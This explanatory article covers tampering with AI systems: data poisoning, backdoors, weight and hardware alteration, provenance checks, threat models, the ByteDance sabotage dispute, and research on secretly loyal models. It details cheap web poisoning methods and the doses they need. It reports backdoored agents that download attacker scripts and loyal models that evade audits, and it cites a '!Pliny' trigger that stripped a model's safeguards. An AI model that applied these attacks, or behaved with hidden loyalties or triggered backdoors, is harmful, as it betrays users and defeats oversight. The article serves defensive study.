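# Tampering with AI training data and hardware: the attacks, the security procedures and how they fail

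## What it means to tamper with an AI system's data or hardware

Tampering with an AI system means deliberately altering, without permission, the data it learns from, the files it consists of, or the machines it runs on. The best-known form is data poisoning, in which an attacker slips altered or invented examples into the training data so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. An attacker can also replace a finished model file with an altered one, or change numbers in a processor's memory while the model is running. The defences are mostly procedures, such as recording where data came from, checking files before loading them, testing models before release and controlling who can touch the hardware.

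### How a model is made, and where someone could alter it

A modern AI model is a large mathematical function that computes an output from an input, such as a question or a photograph, and a long list of numbers called weights. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) represents a language model as a function f from text to text with weights θ. Programmers write the general form of f, which takes fairly little code, and a training program sets θ. The program starts with random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to make the outputs on the training data less wrong. Almost everything specific about the model's behaviour therefore comes from the data.

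A language model learns in stages. In the first and largest, pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. A person reading day and night would need roughly 60,000 years to read that much text, so nobody vets it that way.

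The developer then fine-tunes the model on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset to shape how it behaves. Typically, some people write example answers for the model to imitate, and others compare pairs of its outputs and mark the better one. The developer then saves the weights to a file and loads them onto GPUs, the processors that train and run most AI models. Many organisations skip pretraining and fine-tune a foundation model, which is a general-purpose model that someone else has pretrained. A single alteration to a foundation model or its training data can therefore affect many products.

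| Stage | What someone could alter | NIST's term for the attacker's power |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Web pages, images, labels | Training data control |
| Training | Training code and the libraries it uses | Source code control |
| Fine-tuning | Example answers, human ratings | Training data control |
| Storing and sharing the model | The file of weights | Model control |
| Use | Documents the model looks up while answering | Resource control |
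| Use | Processors, memory, the software that runs them | None |

These powers differ in how directly they change the weights. Someone who poisons data changes the weights only through training and has to predict the result, while someone who edits the weight file, or the copy in memory, changes them immediately. Even a small edit can have a large effect. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for storing weights, flipping one bit (turning a stored 0 into a 1, or the reverse) can turn a weight of 0.5 into a number 39 digits long.

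The last row has a blank because Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and leave attacks on the underlying platforms to general cybersecurity taxonomies. Their glossary includes Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits by rapidly and repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory, but only as a way of learning secrets. A security checklist based on this taxonomy alone would include little about hardware.

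### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Computer security traditionally sorts attacks by what they damage. Theft damages confidentiality because someone reads or copies what should have stayed secret, such as a company's model weights. An outage damages availability because legitimate users cannot get the service. Tampering damages integrity, which means that data and systems remain as authorised people left them and work as those people intended.

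An attacker can corrupt a dataset without taking a copy, or copy a model without affecting how the original works. Tampering and theft also require different controls, because restricting who can read a dataset doesn't stop someone with write permission from corrupting it.

NIST's taxonomy uses the same three headings, with "privacy" in place of confidentiality, and adds a fourth, misuse enablement, for attacks that get round the owner's restrictions on a generative model. It classifies attacks by the attacker's objective, not by what the attacker touched, so poisoning that makes a model useless to everybody counts as an availability attack even though the attacker altered data. Such poisoning is still tampering, but evasion is not, because the attacker leaves the system alone and feeds it a misleading input, such as a photograph with carefully chosen noise added.

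The March 2025 edition is the current final version of the taxonomy. NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November 2026, open for comment until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks against agentic systems, which take actions as well as producing text, and uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition uses "AI".

Data and memory also get corrupted by accident. Labellers make mistakes, software garbles web pages as it copies them, and stray radiation or ageing chips flip bits. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction between accidents and attacks to hallucination, in which a model confidently makes false statements. It treats hallucination as mainly a reliability problem because no attacker is behind it.

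Intent matters technically as well as morally, because accidental errors tend to be scattered, while an attacker can concentrate them. If 100 of the 100,000 road-sign photographs in a training set are mislabelled at random, the other 99,900 contradict the errors, and training mostly averages them away. But suppose the 100 mislabelled photographs all show a stop sign with a yellow sticker, all are labelled "speed limit", and no other photograph has a sticker. Then nothing in the data contradicts the link between the sticker and the label, and the model can learn it without getting worse at anything else. Some hardware safeguards also assume that errors are scattered. Error-correcting memory (ECC) uses extra bits to repair or detect small numbers of bit flips, so it handles occasional accidents better than deliberate attacks.

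### The three aims of poisoning

An attacker who poisons data usually wants one of three things. NIST has a name for each.

- **Making the model generally worse** (availability poisoning). Example: a spam filter blocks so much ordinary mail that the office switches it off.
- **Making it wrong about one chosen thing** (targeted poisoning). Example: a malware scanner works normally but passes one particular program as harmless.
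- **Planting a backdoor** (backdoor poisoning), hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present. Example: a car's camera system reads any stop sign bearing a yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign.

The first kind is the easiest to notice because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, it usually causes a large drop in standard performance figures such as accuracy. Targeted poisoning barely changes them. When the scanner's owner tests it on 10,000 programs, accuracy falls by a hundredth of a percentage point if the chosen program is among them, and otherwise does not fall at all.

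A backdoor's trigger is the input that sets it off. In pictures the trigger may be a small patch, a pattern too faint for people to see, or a physical object, such as the sunglasses and earrings researchers have used against face recognition. In text it may be a rare word or a whole sentence, and Li and colleagues also list writing styles. The attacker has to do more for a backdoor than for the other two aims, since someone has to plant it during training and someone has to present the trigger later. But the attacker can then use it on inputs that did not exist during training.

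For language models, the line between a targeted attack and a backdoor is less clear than these definitions suggest. A model that gives false summaries whenever a certain company's name comes up could count as either, and Vassilev and colleagues classify a similar example as targeted poisoning while calling the phrase a trigger. A practical way to tell them apart is to ask who supplies the input, since ordinary users will mention the company on their own but almost nobody will type a nonsense string that only the attacker knows.

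Researchers measure how well a backdoor works by its attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the model does what the attacker wanted. If testers put the yellow sticker on 1,000 stop signs and the model reads 940 of them as speed-limit signs, the rate is 94%. This rate needs to be compared with that of an untampered model, which might misread 50 of the same signs simply because the sticker covers part of the lettering. The backdoor would then account for only 89 of the 94 percentage points. A reader also needs to know the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, called clean accuracy, because a backdoor that makes the model much worse at its other work will soon be noticed.

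Tampering with AI data and hardware predates today's language models. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers fed fake network traffic to a program that learned to recognise computer worms. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues wrote spam full of words from legitimate mail, and a filter that trained on it began to treat legitimate mail as spam. Around 2016 real attackers sent millions of emails to try to mistrain Gmail's filter so that later malicious messages would get through. BadNets, the first backdoor poisoning attack, followed in 2017. Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed their labels, and the classifier learned to give the attacker's label to any picture with the patch. Hardware attacks developed separately. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel,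 showed that a program could flip bits in ordinary memory chips just by repeatedly reading nearby rows, the effect behind Rowhammer.

### Why tampering with a learned system is hard to find

Ordinary software can also hide malicious behaviour, sometimes very well, but a programmer wrote each of its rules. A reviewer can compare yesterday's version with today's and read the lines that changed, and the malicious instruction is among them.

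No single number in a file of weights encodes an instruction such as "treat a stickered stop sign as a speed-limit sign", because training spreads the influence of each example over a great many numbers. Comparing versions of a model does not help much, since further training shifts weights throughout the model whether or not the data were clean. Repeating the training and looking for differences does not work either, because training involves random choices and two untampered runs on the same data will normally end with different weights. Vassilev and colleagues cite this randomness as one reason why the program-verification methods used for cryptographic protocols are hard to apply to machine learning.

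A tampered model can pass every normal test because testers try the inputs they expect to see in use, and an attacker picks a trigger that is not among them. Testers cannot try every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token phrases, and testing a million of them per second would take about ten billion years. Defenders have better methods than blind search, including some that work backwards from a model to its likely trigger, but most of these methods assume that the trigger is a fixed pattern.

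Khaddaj and colleagues, whose work Vassilev and colleagues summarise, found that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack. A model trained on unaltered photographs may learn to treat grass as evidence that the animal in the picture is a cow, and a model trained on poisoned ones learns in the same way to treat a sticker as evidence of a speed limit. Both are regularities in the training data, so telling them apart takes outside knowledge of what the data should contain. This makes provenance, the record of where data or a file came from and who has changed it, more important for a learned system than for a program that people can read.

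### What hashes and signatures prove

Provenance records depend on two cryptographic tools. The first is the hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for SHA-256, a common one). Changing one character of the file gives a completely different string, and cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. Anyone with a trustworthy copy of the hash can therefore download the file from any source, recompute the hash, and confirm that the file is identical. Vassilev and colleagues recommend this as a basic check on training data from the web, with the provider publishing the hashes and the downloader comparing them.

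A hash mismatch shows that a file has changed, but not whether the cause was sabotage or a faulty disk. A match is only as trustworthy as the copy of the hash used for the comparison, because somebody who can replace a file on a download page can often replace the hash printed next to it.

Digital signatures deal with that second problem. The publisher uses a secret key to compute a signature from the file's hash. Everyone else has a matching public key, with which they can check the signature but cannot make a new one. An attacker who alters the file cannot produce a valid signature for it without the secret key, so a valid signature proves that the file is unchanged since someone with that key signed it. The user still has to know whose key it is and trust that nobody has stolen it.

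Neither a matching hash nor a valid signature is evidence that a file's contents are good. If a dataset was poisoned before the publisher computed its hash, the poisoned dataset will still match. The person who signed a model may have been careless, may have fine-tuned someone else's model without knowing it was backdoored, or may be the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues therefore put cleaning a dataset before protecting its integrity. Both checks also apply to a file only at the moment of checking. If a bit flips in GPU memory after the weights are loaded, the running model changes, but the file on disk still matches its hash and has a valid signature.

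## Working out who could tamper, and where

Hashes and signatures reveal changes only in the files somebody thought to check. An organisation therefore begins by working out which data, files and machines its system depends on, and who could alter them. Security engineers call the result a threat model. Building one for an AI system takes four steps.

1. Draw the path from the source of the data to the decision that the system affects, including every copy, supplier and machine on the way.
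2. List everyone who can write to each point, meaning everyone who can change what is there.
3. Estimate what an alteration at each point would cost an attacker, and what it would do to the system.
4. Rank the points and protect the worst ones first.

The second step is easy to leave incomplete because managers think of people, while permissions are attached to accounts, some of which belong to backup programs, suppliers' engineers or contractors who left last year. The list should also include the maintainers of software libraries, since an altered library runs on every machine that installs it. This was the route in the incident involving the LiteLLM library and the data supplier Mercor.

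### A worked example

Suppose a hospital wants a system that reads chest X-rays and moves suspected cases of collapsed lung to the top of the radiologist's queue. It takes 60,000 old X-rays from its image archive and pays an outside firm to label them. It then downloads a pretrained base model and fine-tunes it on rented GPUs. The finished model receives new X-rays over the network that connects the scanners.

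All the figures below are illustrative. "Missed cases" means collapsed lungs that the system would overlook before anybody noticed the tampering.

| Point | Who can change things there | A cheap way to tamper | Cost to attacker | Missed cases | Missed cases per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling firm | 25 labellers, 2 supervisors | Bribe a labeller to mark 300 collapsed lungs as normal | $5,000 | 60 | 12 |
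| Image archive | 40 hospital staff, 3 supplier's engineers | Use a stolen password to swap images after labelling | $4,000 | 40 | 10 |
| Downloaded base model | The publisher, anyone with its password | Upload a backdoored version | $20,000 | 100 | 5 |
| Scanner network | 12 network staff, anyone who connects a device | Alter new X-rays on their way to the model | $3,000 | 6 | 2 |
| Rented GPUs | The rental company's administrators | Bribe one to alter the weights | $200,000 | 100 | 0.5 |

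On these numbers, the hospital should start with the labelling firm. It could pay a second firm to relabel a random tenth of the images, which would include about 30 of the 300 false labels. Thirty errors among 6,000 images might pass for ordinary disagreement, so the hospital should also check each labeller's error rate, which requires a record of who labelled each image. One labeller handles about 2,400 images, of which about 240 would be in the sample, so the bribed labeller would have an error rate of at least one in eight.

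The ranking depends on guesses. If a stolen password cost $3,000 instead of $4,000, the archive would rank first, so the hospital should treat the top two as tied. The rented GPUs would stay last unless the bribe cost less than a quarter of the estimate.

The likely point of attack also depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants to harm one particular patient would choose the scanner network, because altering that patient's X-ray is enough. A labeller with a grudge needs no bribe, which cuts the cost to almost nothing. The hospital should also sort its list by person, since an engineer who maintains both the archive and the scanner network can tamper with both, and can perhaps use access to one to hide evidence of tampering with the other.

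### From a lone web author to a state

The usual scale for describing attackers on AI developers comes from RAND, a US research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues sorted attackers into five classes by what they can do, and defined a security level for each. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, published a summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*. The summary lists 38 distinct ways of attacking, with an estimate of how feasible each would be for each class. The examples of tampering in the right-hand column below are not RAND's.

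| Level | Attackers it should stop | Tampering such an attacker might try |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Publishing false web pages for a developer to collect |
| SL2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets | Taking over a model publisher's account |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Changing training code from inside the company |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on routine operations | Breaking into a data supplier |
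| SL5 | The most capable states, on a top-priority operation | Altering hardware before delivery |

RAND designed the scale for theft, and it fits tampering less well. A thief has to get into the developer's systems, so a developer that can keep out a state can also keep out an amateur. But an amateur can poison pretraining data just by publishing a web page that the developer later collects, so a company could meet SL5 for its weights and still train on that page.

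This has already happened by accident, according to Dave Banerjee, a researcher at the think tank IAPS. Pliny the Liberator, a security researcher, had posted so many jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety rules) on X that Grok 4, which was trained on X posts, dropped its safeguards when a user typed "!Pliny". A threat model for tampering therefore has to record both each attacker's resources and the access they already have.

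Work since 2024 has mostly extended RAND's scale. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts it to research ideas and training methods, with 44 ways of attacking and five matching security levels, but it still addresses the harm from disclosure. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to bring US developers up to the top level. Some of that level's requirements, such as purpose-built facilities and specially procured hardware, take years to plan.

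### Insiders and the ByteDance case

RAND places insiders alongside criminal groups because insiders start with access that others would have to steal. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, and accused him of sabotaging model training. In an internal notice of 5 November 2024, the company alleged that Tian was unhappy with how his team shared out resources, and that in June and July he had written and altered code to attack the training of the team's research projects. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reported the notice in *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026).

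ByteDance also said that no commercial project had suffered, and that online claims that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost millions of dollars were exaggerated, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting Bytedance AI training* (2024).

Tian admits to much less than the company alleges. In an October 2026 podcast, he said that another intern had been taking colleagues' computing time and stopping their programs. He said he responded by using a program written with GPT to stall or stop that intern's jobs, about five times in about ten days. He denied touching anyone else's experiments or wanting the GPUs for himself.

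Within a day, former colleagues published a far more serious account, which five of them signed. The business site 虎嗅 (Huxiu) describes it in *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026). The former colleagues allege that the sabotage lasted from March to July 2024 and affected two projects, the image generator LlamaGen and the video generator Goku. They say that in March Tian added random noise to the weights of a language model that LlamaGen used, then rescaled the weights so that their overall size looked normal. Nobody suspected sabotage at the time, and the trouble ended when a LlamaGen researcher downloaded a fresh copy of the weights.

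The colleagues say that he later altered the training cluster's copies of PyTorch, the software library that ran the training. One alleged change doubled the gradients, the calculated corrections to the weights, while the logs still showed normal values. Another made processes randomly lose contact with the rest of the group, with odds between one in 262,144 and one in about 2.1 million.

Even such small odds can cause frequent failures, because training repeats the same operations constantly. If 500 processes each communicated once a second, odds of one in a million would cause a failure about every half hour. Large training runs also fail without sabotage. Huxiu's article cites Meta's Llama 3, whose run on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. The Goku team therefore had good reason to suspect faulty equipment, and colleagues in Beijing,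 Shanghai and Seattle took shifts to watch the training around the clock. They allege that Tian attended the troubleshooting meetings and adjusted his code in response to what he learned there.

Tian's colleagues say they found the cause by luck. On 30 July someone noticed an odd change in one machine's copy of PyTorch, and the login records showed that only the owner and Tian had used that machine. The next day another colleague found suspicious scripts in Tian's personal directory. The colleagues say the altered files had kept their old modification dates, so sorting files by date would have missed them. Comparing the files' hashes with those of a trusted copy of PyTorch would have found them.

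ByteDance sued in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. According to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), the trial court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the 8-million-yuan claim and the demand for an apology. The article also reports that Tian forfeited his intern wages, but Tian says the 500,000 yuan is those wages plus the company's legal costs. ByteDance appealed, and the higher court had not ruled by mid-October 2026. The reported judgment does not settle which account of the sabotage is right.

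In another Beijing case, a criminal court imposed a much heavier penalty. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports that an algorithm engineer surnamed Wang was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system and had to pay the employer about 204,000 yuan. The site describes it as the city's first criminal case over damage to an AI model.

Even by Tian's account, an intern could stop a colleague's training job without anyone's approval. Ordinary controls would have made that harder. A team can let each person stop only their own jobs, require a second person to approve changes to shared libraries, and record people's actions in logs they cannot edit. If the colleagues are right about the meetings, a team that cannot explain repeated failures should also ask a small, separate group to look for sabotage.

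### Why protecting weights from theft is not enough

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that protecting AI systems used in government requires preserving their integrity. The core of the argument, which Banerjee gives in an earlier essay, is that a developer could prevent anyone from stealing its weights and still release a poisoned model. He writes that RAND's report made the case for confidentiality, but that nobody has produced an equivalent framework for integrity.

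Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody needs to steal them, but tampering is still a risk. Users need to know that they have the right file and that nobody poisoned the training data.

Some controls, such as limiting who can log in to a training cluster, hinder both thieves and saboteurs. But some integrity controls do nothing against theft, and a few make it easier. Banerjee recommends that developers keep signed records of how they trained a model and on what data, with hashes at each stage, and regularly compare the running weights with a reference hash. That comparison would detect an attacker's swap of the model for a poisoned one after training, which careful handling of the data cannot prevent. Developers also need to keep old versions of the weights to check for sudden changes, and every stored version is another copy that a thief could take.

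Banerjee considers direct changes to weights a lesser threat than poisoned data because they leave clear traces. Adding random noise, for example, makes a model's error rate jump above that of the last saved version. He adds that developers in a hurry may not look. The LlamaGen allegation, if true, is an example of such a missed check. The researchers could have compared their weights with the public copy at any time, but they had no reason to think of it.

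### Bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

Banerjee separates sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. He describes three forms of subversion.

The crudest attack gives a model a broad bias, such as favouring the Chinese Communist Party whenever politics comes up. Banerjee is not very worried about this, because testers can find such a bias by asking many political questions.

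A simple backdoor is harder to find, but the attacker has to choose between one that triggers often and one that stays hidden. A coding model that inserts security flaws whenever it recognises American government code would do great damage, but testers would have many chances to notice it before release. If the model does so only when it reads the text "var_47", testers will almost certainly miss it, but it can harm only code that contains that text.

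A secretly loyal model would escape this trade-off because it would judge for itself when and how to advance one party's interests. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* ranks such models by how wide a range of situations sets off the behaviour and how freely the model chooses its actions. A simple backdoor ranks low on both. Banerjee thinks full secret loyalty is the gravest long-term threat, partly because a loyal model could pass the loyalty on to the models it helps to build. His argument assumes that training can reliably instil such a disposition and that nobody can easily prove it is there. He finds both assumptions plausible but is fairly unsure of them.

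Nobody has seen a fully loyal model. Banerjee wrote, before May 2026, that models at the time lacked the awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme for an attacker, though he expected that to change soon. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* similarly holds that such attacks could become truly catastrophic only with much more capable AI. Neither point is a lasting reassurance, since both depend on model capabilities, which are changing quickly.

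A limited version already exists in the laboratory. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 on about 60,000 invented conversations. They wanted each model to encourage violence or sabotage when the user already held extreme views and the act would help one particular politician, and to behave normally otherwise. The models encouraged such acts in about 70% of new test conversations that met both conditions, and in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians.

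Auditors who could only chat with the models, or write the start of the models' answers, detected no secret loyalties when they knew only that a model might have one, or even when they knew what kind of user triggered it. Once they knew which politician to ask about, they succeeded between 0% and 17% of the time, depending on the model and the method.

The attack was easier to detect in the training data. In one experiment, where only about 3% of the conversations were poisoned, Lamerton and Roger had another language model rate 100 random conversations for how worrying they were, and one of the three with the highest rating was poisoned. They warn that an attacker could write subtler data to avoid this check.

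These results answer only part of the objection. The models had learned one kind of response to one kind of user, which is much closer to a backdoor than to an agent that looks for opportunities. An ordinary backdoor with a fixed phrase worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples, while even this narrow loyalty needed about 60,000 to reach 70%. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, also argues that defenders have structural advantages.

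*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, describes the nearest case outside the laboratory. It reports that a widely used model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model favoured that person, but this does not establish that anyone planted the behaviour.

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a position paper, includes executives of the company that built a model among the people the model might secretly serve. An ordinary threat model can easily leave executives out, because they approve the access rules and often have exceptions to them. The paper therefore advises developers not to trust anyone, including executives, with access to the training process by default.

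## Collecting training text from the open web

Someone can poison pretraining data without access to the developer's systems, because most of the text comes from crawlers, programs that follow links and save whatever is on a page when they visit. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, instead of running their own crawler. They extract the text from each page, filter out pages that look like junk, remove duplicates and train on the rest.

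An outsider therefore has to get text onto a page that a developer will collect, and the text has to survive the processing. Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two cheap ways for an outsider to change the data.

### Buying expired domains

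Some datasets list web addresses without including the content. LAION-400M, for example, contains the addresses and captions of about 400 million images. Copyright, privacy and storage costs discourage publishers from distributing the images, so each user downloads them from the original sites, sometimes years later.

Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and decide what every address on that domain returns. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because later users of a dataset get different content at an address from what the dataset's publisher saw. They tested it on images, but it can affect any dataset that consists of web addresses.

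At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. To see whether people still downloaded such datasets, the team bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets, set them to return only error messages, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The researchers measured the possible damage on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten pictures, they picked an unrelated word, such as "apple", and replaced 1,000 images that had the word in their captions with copies of the picture. A model trained on the altered dataset gave six of the ten pictures the wrong label, although each attack had changed only 0.00025% of the images. The researchers also searched two datasets for real attacks, looking for domains where both the owner and the images had changed,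 and found nothing malicious.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, so a false edit made at a random moment would rarely end up in a training set. But Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site and instead publishes regular snapshots of all its articles, which developers download.

In 2022 the English Wikipedia snapshot began on the 1st and 20th of each month, and the software copied articles in order of their ID numbers. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. In an attack they call frontrunning, someone who edited the article just before it was copied could leave false text in the snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer removed it from the live site ten minutes later.

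Frontrunning takes no money, only the effort of editing. The researchers made no edits, but estimated from 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history that an attacker could have put false text into 6.5% of English articles. In practice, Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would stop anyone from altering that many, though the estimate also allows the attacker only one try per article. Smaller Wikipedias were often easier targets because their snapshots take less time and are more predictable. Of 35 other languages, 22 had a higher rate than English, and the highest was 25.3%.

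### Posting comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines how an attacker could reach the rest of the web by posting automatically in public comment sections on other people's pages.

The team estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages sampled from Common Crawl. To avoid harming real sites, they swapped test text for existing comments in saved copies of the pages, then ran the copies through Dolma 3's processing steps. About 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore:

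0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To get 250 documents into the dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages, or about 6,300 if all of them had comment sections. The true numbers may be higher, since the estimate ignores any blocks on automated posting, and other developers filter differently. Online adverts also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but they did not work because the plain text that developers extract leaves out the text of adverts.

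### How many poisoned documents it takes

Whether 250 documents are enough depends on what the attacker wants. Researchers used to measure poisoned text as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look fairly safe. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, more than most attackers could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than the percentage.

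The team pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using a computing budget well, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, for eight combinations of model and dataset size. For each combination, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data, and ran each setup three times.

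Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The model was supposed to learn to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The team measured the gibberish with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

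The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so the successful dose for the largest model was:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

The model with 13 billion weights trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, yet the same 250 documents backdoored both. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may make up for the poisoned documents being a smaller share of the training text. As with the yellow sticker on the stop sign, nothing in the clean text contradicts the backdoor.

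The same pattern held for a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The team planted it by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a copy saved halfway through. But further training on clean text gradually lowered this backdoor's success rate from nearly 100%, by amounts that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned data.

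Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. When the number of poisoned examples was fixed, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success rate. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. A company therefore can't protect a fine-tuning dataset just by making it bigger.

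The figure of 250 from the pretraining result applies only to a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and mostly a nuisance. The team also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant.

### Backdoors that survive training into an agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and included the later training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that carries out requests by issuing computer commands. This training used the usual example answers and rated pairs, as well as practice on tasks that a program could mark.

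The backdoor made the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's web address. The attacker could change the script at any time, so a single backdoor could serve many purposes. A rare string of punctuation triggered one version, and the attacker would have to place that string where the agent would read it. The other version responded to ordinary file paths containing the company name "anthropic", which a user might well type without the attacker's help.

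The table gives the share of prompts that produced the attacker's command after all the clean training, averaged over three runs.

| Model size | File path, single try | File path, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, single try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

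The 32-try figures apply to an attacker who gets many chances and needs only one success. A user who made one request to the largest model would face a risk of about one in two. The gap between the triggers may be partly due to differences in the prompts. Prompts with file paths asked the agent to set something up, which often involves downloading a script anyway, while prompts with the rare string asked for routine jobs such as checking files, and the team had excluded requests to download or install anything.

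Standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor. On five common tests, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5%, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. When the routine jobs did not include the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of tries.

The style of the poisoned documents mattered a lot. Some were transcripts in which an agent saw the trigger and issued the command. Others stated the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary technical writing, such as a programmer's note about a routine repair. With the file-path trigger, the technical documents reached 92.7% in the largest model, while the transcripts reached only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training easily overwrites a habit of response but does not correct a false belief that the model can apply in new situations. The technical documents are also harder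 to filter out because they look like normal text.

#### Why larger models were more vulnerable

All three model sizes trained on the same amount of text and poison, so a larger dose can't explain why the attack worked better on the larger models. Hu and colleagues think larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through later training, which is plausible, but they did not test it directly. Individual runs also varied widely. With the file-path trigger, the three runs at 1.7 billion weights ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

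In single runs with 50,000 rare-string documents and training text in an amount suited to each model's size, the 32-try rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The trend with size is therefore clearer at the full dose than at lower ones.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend. They poisoned models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights with text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, again at 0.1% of the training tokens. After pretraining, the largest model preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did, and the smallest 18.6 points more often. Fine-tuning on clean data cut these gaps to 2.6 and 7.4 points. The trends may differ because Graf and colleagues reused 40 short question-and-answer pairs for each rivalry, while Hu and colleagues wrote documents on thousands of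 topics in dozens of styles. These two experiments are not enough to predict how a much larger model would respond.

#### The lowest dose that worked

The smallest amount of poisoned text that had any effect in Hu and colleagues' experiments was 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor worked reliably with a similar amount, 420,000 tokens. At Hu and colleagues' smallest effective amount, their agent backdoor appeared at least once in 32 tries on only 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of single tries.

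Even the 1.4% is uncertain, because it comes from one run of the largest model with the rare string, and using 20 times as many documents gave only 0.8%. Every agent run with 250 documents scored 0%, so the threshold of 250 doesn't apply to this harder behaviour, at least at these sizes.

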